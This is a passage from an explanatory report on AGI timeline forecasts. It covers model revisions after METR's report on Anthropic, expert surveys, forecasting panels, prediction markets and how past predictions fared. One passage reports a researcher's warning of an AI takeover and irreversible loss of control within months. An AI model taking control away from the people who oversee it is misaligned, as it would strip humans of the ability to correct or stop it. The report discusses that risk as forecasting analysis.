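|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
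| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagree about how late an Automated Coder could arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Halstead's date for the same probability was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070.

In their April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite new METR measurements in which time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That second change alone shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

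The November revision was much larger, since a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. It was mainly caused by METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) leave out the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes, and calculate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

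They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
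| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | during 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these calculations use data from inside Anthropic, much of it reported by the company or its staff, so an error in that data could affect several of them at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

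The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and the last method discards those that don't fit new evidence. If only 4% fit, 400 of 10,000 simulations remain, all with unusually fast settings. This is correct if the model is right and events have followed one of its less likely paths. But when something happens to which the model gave a very low probability, the model itself may be wrong, and the remaining simulations may match what happened in November for the wrong reasons. Adding a second piece of evidence, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May, makes the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so the February 2027 forecast deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

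### Criticisms of the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model assumes that more of the same research will turn a superhuman AI researcher into an AI that outdoes experts at virtually everything. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this assumption. They think progress in law, medicine or management needs data from those fields, which a faster AI laboratory cannot produce on its own. METR's report gives them no reason to change their view.

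Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers anything like seven times as fast, a figure he had used earlier to explain METR's estimate. Under the same formula, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest models, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. However, they were comparing the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI. Their answers leave out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the true uplift must be higher, as Tadepalli accepts.

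If AI accounts for less of the acceleration, more of it must come from spending. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If so, a feedback model that assumes AI causes most of the acceleration will predict too early a date.

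Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence. Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better AI to help them, but DeepMind's new Gemini models have largely closed the gap between publicly released models. DeepMind's published figures on automated research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the companies' unreleased models may still be further apart.

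Naam compares the forecasts with what agents do at work. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, agents complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those that agents inside OpenAI and Google now complete with 80% reliability. With a doubling time of four months, a 100-fold gap would delay the scenario by only a little over two years, so Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening. The newer uplift method partly avoids his criticism because it doesn't rely on METR's task lengths, but it does rely on employees' opinions of their own productivity.

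Even some people who expect AGI soon think the November forecast is too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without any attempt to slow AI development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

None of these models has had the kind of outside scrutiny that climate or economic models get. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the assumptions of the influential models and compare those models' predictions with events. The AI Futures Project's public revisions make this easier, because readers can see which input changed and by how much.

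### What a deliberate slowdown does to the date

A model that calculates when progress will reach some level assumes that people keep pursuing it. If they slow down, the date moves later, even if everything else in the model is correct. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher is 12 months away at full speed. If governments or companies halve the pace for a year, that year produces only six months' worth of progress, and the milestone arrives after 18 months. A complete six-month pause would cause the same delay. The delay would be shorter if companies kept building data centres during the pause and could then run larger experiments when it ended.

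Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not settled whether to assume this, and some had assumed the opposite of what the model's documentation implied. Part of the difference between the April and August dates could therefore reflect a change in what the dates mean. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters call for one in the same post.

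To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction of what will happen, one has to add the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 15% with one, and thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is

$$0.6\times0.60+0.4\times0.15=0.42$$

A forecaster can say that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if development proceeds at full speed, but that it probably won't arrive that year because development may be slower.

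A conditional forecast is more useful to a government than an overall probability, because it separates what the technology allows from what the government might do. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a date would change under different policies. But a conditional forecast is harder to check. If forecasts of 2027 frighten companies into slowing down and AGI doesn't arrive that year, the forecasters can reply that they had assumed no slowdown. To keep this from excusing every wrong forecast, they would need to say in advance how large a slowdown counts and how much it would delay AGI.

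## What experts and forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have fared

A forecasting model turns its builders' judgement about many inputs into a date for AGI. In surveys, panels and prediction markets, people forecast the date directly. Answers collected between 2023 and 2026 range from the view that AGI already exists to dates in the next century, and much of that range comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded. People have been forecasting AI for about 70 years, and the forecasts that can now be checked include large errors in both directions.

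### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It invites people who recently published at leading AI conferences and asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 results. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, summarises the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

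| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Even the newest answers predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every later model, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. Some respondents also thought HLMI might come earlier than the headline dates. In 2023, respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

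AI Impacts asks for these forecasts in two ways. Some respondents give the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give the probability that it will exist within certain numbers of years. AI Impacts then calculates a single date:

1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, so that every year has a probability.
2. Average all the curves.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

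The result can differ from what the middle respondent thinks. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the method gives 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates such as 2116, because the curve fills in the years that respondents did not discuss.

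The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has narrowed from 69 years to 56, but it is still hard to explain. It may arise because people asked about full automation consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answer. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring more difficulties to mind than the phrase "every task" does. Slow adoption by employers is a less plausible explanation, because AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. It also assigns people to one question or the other at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from more sceptical people answering about full automation.

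Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023), doubts that respondents thought through their dates for when machines could outdo people at every task and when they could do every job. Their answers put the second date two human generations after the first, even though the tasks include AI research. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts considers the reason for this gap unclear. The first date may be too early because people answered an abstract question carelessly, or the second too late because they thought about a few very hard jobs.

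### Who answers and how the wording affects the date

In the newest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It kept 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objects that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have given different answers.

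AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in advance. It also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because they misunderstand them. These precautions help, but AI Impacts could only compare groups by known traits, such as career stage, and not by the opinions of people who did not reply. If the 10% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and everyone else would have given 30%, the average across everyone invited would be 32%.

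Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because the survey finds people through their publications and those companies publish less than they used to. Their staff have seen unreleased models, so the survey may be missing some of the best-informed people.

The wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. People asked for the probability of arrival by a given year usually imply later dates than people asked for the year when arrival reaches a given probability, though the two questions are logically equivalent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were nearly identical in 2022 and 2023, so wording cannot account for the 13-year fall in the date for HLMI between those years, even though the fall is no larger than this effect.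 The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of any particular arrival date.

Comparing surveys with different definitions can hide such a change. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median 50% chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90% by 2075. Their HLMI only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey gave a similar date, 2042, for a much harder achievement.

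### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community about how AGI might be reached (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

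This result doesn't quite show that most researchers think current methods cannot lead to AGI, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect AGI from scaling combined with ordinary improvements. The 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, only slightly over 55% chose reasoning. Of those, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a view close to Marcus's. AAAI published these results in March 2025, before most of the progress in agents.

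A poll from October 2026 covered current methods more directly. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. For the poll, AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

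| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What does AGI require? | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| When will AGI arrive? | It already exists | 22.3% |
| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |

66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% thought it required a breakthrough, at least 18% must have held both views. Unless they thought that AGI existed and still required a breakthrough, these respondents expected the breakthrough within five years. With only 103 respondents and no clear account of who declined to take part, the exact percentages mean little. But the overlap shows that some researchers who think current understanding is insufficient still expect AGI soon.

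### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In the April and May 2026 survey, the median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

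*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of LEAP, attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

Readers can easily misinterpret the answers to one LEAP question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to reading the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects colleagues to disagree, might answer 20%, 60% and 20%. A reader would then think she gave rapid progress a 20%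 chance, when she considered it impossible.

The scenarios may also have influenced the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable answer. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, but that makes the forecast partly about what other people will say.

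### Metaculus and prediction markets

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction, and the site combines them. On 26 July 2026, its roughly 1,800 forecasters had a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", and about 1,900 had a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both dates predate METR's report on Anthropic. In early 2026 the median for the more demanding question was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which also gives a median of about 50 years ahead in 2020. (TechBullion misstates the date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so its figures need some caution.)

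The Metaculus questions use lists of tests instead of a general definition. A weakly general AI must do well on a school mathematics exam, play an old video game, solve pronoun puzzles and pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize. The harder question adds a longer Turing test and the assembly of a model car. The forecast dates therefore depend partly on when someone runs these tests on one system. A company with an AI that could do most office work might see no reason to have it assemble a model car.

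Prediction markets add a financial reward for being right, but it works badly over long periods. Suppose a share pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and another pays $1 if it has not. Traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so a certain dollar in ten years is worth only

$$\frac{1}{1.05^{10}}\approx \$0.61$$

today. If everyone thought AGI had a 50% chance, either share would be worth about 31 cents to them. The price of the "yes" share could then be anywhere from 31 to 69 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Some exchanges pay interest on traders' money, which narrows this range. A trader may also doubt that winning a bet on AGI would be much use if AGI had made money less valuable or caused a disaster.

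Short-dated markets avoid some of these problems, but someone still has to decide whether AGI has arrived. In January 2026, prices on Kalshi implied a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and prices on Polymarket implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The prices are not comparable, because the contracts have different deadlines and only Kalshi's requires a particular company to succeed.

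Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with short deadlines. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AGI in 2047 would be more than 7,000 days away. The same limit applies to the AI systems that matched superforecasters on similar questions in a July 2026 analysis.

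### Revisions by Hassabis, Legg and Christiano

Hassabis has moved his forecast earlier several times, partly because of the progress of AI agents. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could take two to three years, Tom's Guide reports. Over those ten months, the middle of his range moved about four years earlier.

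Legg has hardly changed his forecast. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that it centred on 2028 for human-level AGI, and in late 2025 he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. If such a system arrives around then, his forecast will have been far more accurate than most surveys of the time. But "minimal AGI" is easier to reach than what he calls full AGI.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, is harder to place on the same scale. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Building one would require abilities far beyond AGI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very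 near term". After METR's report on Anthropic, he predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. He was describing a danger he thinks could arrive that soon, and did not give a median date for AGI. An AI might take control of important computers while still being unable to do many ordinary jobs.

These people all have interests that could influence what they say. Hassabis leads a company that benefits when investors expect AGI soon. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. Christiano wants companies to pause until AI is safer, and an early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. A sceptical professor may also have an interest, if AGI from current methods would make decades of work on alternatives look mistaken.

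A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Elon Musk's predictions show why checking is needed. He predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and told the World Economic Forum in January that it would arrive by the end of the year, TechBullion reports. He can claim success under a definition loose enough to include GPT-6 Astra, but few forecasters would accept that definition.

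### Predictions from the 1950s to 2012

The field's founders were often much too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 30 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

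Their optimism had some basis. Simon and his colleagues had already built a program that proved theorems in logic, which looked like one of the hardest things people do. But it worked on small problems, and the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly for such programs to handle larger ones. Simon and Minsky also assumed that seeing and moving would be comparatively easy, since people do both without effort. They treated success at a task people find difficult as a measure of how close they were to general intelligence. People now risk making the same inference from benchmarks.

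In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from as early as 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like other people's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like ones whose dates had not yet come. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the predictions deserved little confidence. People's judgment improves when they soon find out whether they were right, but anyone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 1990 had to wait 20 years to find out.

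AI Impacts' newest result, a wait of 18 years, falls within the same range of 15 to 25 years. The date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. If the date always seemed about 20 years away, as a sceptic could argue, it should have moved one year later each year. The samples also differ. Armstrong and Sotala studied people who had chosen to publish predictions, many of whom were enthusiasts, while AI Impacts surveys researchers who might otherwise never have named a date.

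### How recent forecasts compared with progress

Since 2024, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines his figures with a result from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

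| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
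| Share of work tasks that AI assists with, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro as a LEAP panellist, and both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, yet models scored more than twice what he predicted, a year before the date he was forecasting for. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

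The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet generally accepted the result. If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of success within 21 months. The median LEAP expert was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted a success of this kind, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

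Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores on tests. If ability grows steadily, the odds of success tend to double at regular intervals, so the percentage score rises by unequal steps. One doubling raises a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. Models that seem stuck near zero on a test can therefore be only a few doublings from a high score.

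The leaders of AI companies have been better forecasters than their reputation suggests. Todd estimates that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

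Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, so this was not an independent test. Several of the errors also have the same cause. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would have been wrong about the olympiad, FrontierMath and open problems, so those errors shouldn't count as three separate failures. But revenue also grew faster than expected, and AI improved faster than expected at competitive programming, so underestimating progress in mathematics does not explain all the errors.

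### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave a scenario with enough dated detail for people to check it. Its own estimate in February 2026 was that progress had reached about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August its estimate was 70% to 90% of that pace, Todd reports.

In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress ran at two thirds of the scenario's pace, this would happen in early 2028, and at 90% of the pace, in May 2027. These dates come from stretching the scenario's timeline and are not its authors' forecasts. Observer reports that the authors moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. That range matches Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January medians for the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone, so the article seems to have treated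 that milestone as AGI.

The scenario was also meant to show the most likely course of events, which can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but AGI still has an 80% chance of not arriving that year. The scenario's writers should therefore usually have expected slower progress than it describes.

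The scenario's accuracy depends on the measure. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Mowshowitz reports that, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Lifland calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. By these measures, progress went from two thirds of the expected pace to faster than expected within a year. But the events before 2027 were mostly extensions of existing trends. The later ones depend on AI making AI research several times faster, so accurate early predictions are limited evidence for the rest.

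### Why accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to AGI

Predicting recent progress well is weak evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress will score well during a period of fast progress, whatever their reasons, and may do badly if progress slows in 2027, as Ord expects. A year and a half is too short to tell whether a forecaster understands AI well or just happened to have the right inclination.

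Benchmark scores are also easier to predict than AGI. A program can mark the answers, the score is public within months, and developers know what to improve. Nobody has a comparable measure for most of a manager's or teacher's work. Two people can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, as Epoch AI's contrast between Lifland and Erdil illustrates. Todd describes AI beating most forecasts on tests while barely affecting employment, which is compatible with both views. Employers might have been slow to adopt an AI that could do most jobs, or the tests might have missed abilities that those jobs require.

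Mathematics provides some evidence for trusting benchmarks. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI solved open problems in the same month he recorded its 94% score on FrontierMath. Law, management and scientific experiments may be different, because a computer usually cannot check the answer.

There is also no simple way to use the errors in recent forecasts to correct a predicted date. Suppose an expert expects AGI in 2050, but AI progress is twice as fast as the expert assumed. If the remaining work is like the work that benchmarks measure, the wait shrinks from 24 years to 12, and AGI arrives in 2038. But if the expert thinks AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, faster progress on existing benchmarks may hardly change the date.

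### When many forecasts move together

Surveys, forecasting sites and computer models have all moved towards earlier dates since 2020, but they share much of their information. Metaculus forecasters read METR's measurements, and the AI Futures Project has used them in its model. Researchers who answer surveys have seen the same new systems as everyone else. Sarma and colleagues describe the methods as independent and argue that their agreement strengthens the evidence for the shift, but the shared information makes that agreement weaker evidence than they suggest.

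Shared errors greatly reduce the value of asking more people. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* equally good forecasts is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, because none has been settled yet, but it is probably high among people who follow the same news.

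In late 2026, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and several others revised their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. Their revisions are some evidence that the report is right, because these are careful people who could have rejected it. But if METR overestimated the acceleration, they have all probably revised too far. A similar finding at another company, based on different data, would be better confirmation than more revisions based on the same report.

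Forecasts have also changed direction before. *AI 2027* postponed its dates in the winter of 2025–26 and then moved them earlier three times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks many of the latest revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. If he is right, some of the sudden movement after METR's report came from information forecasters already had.
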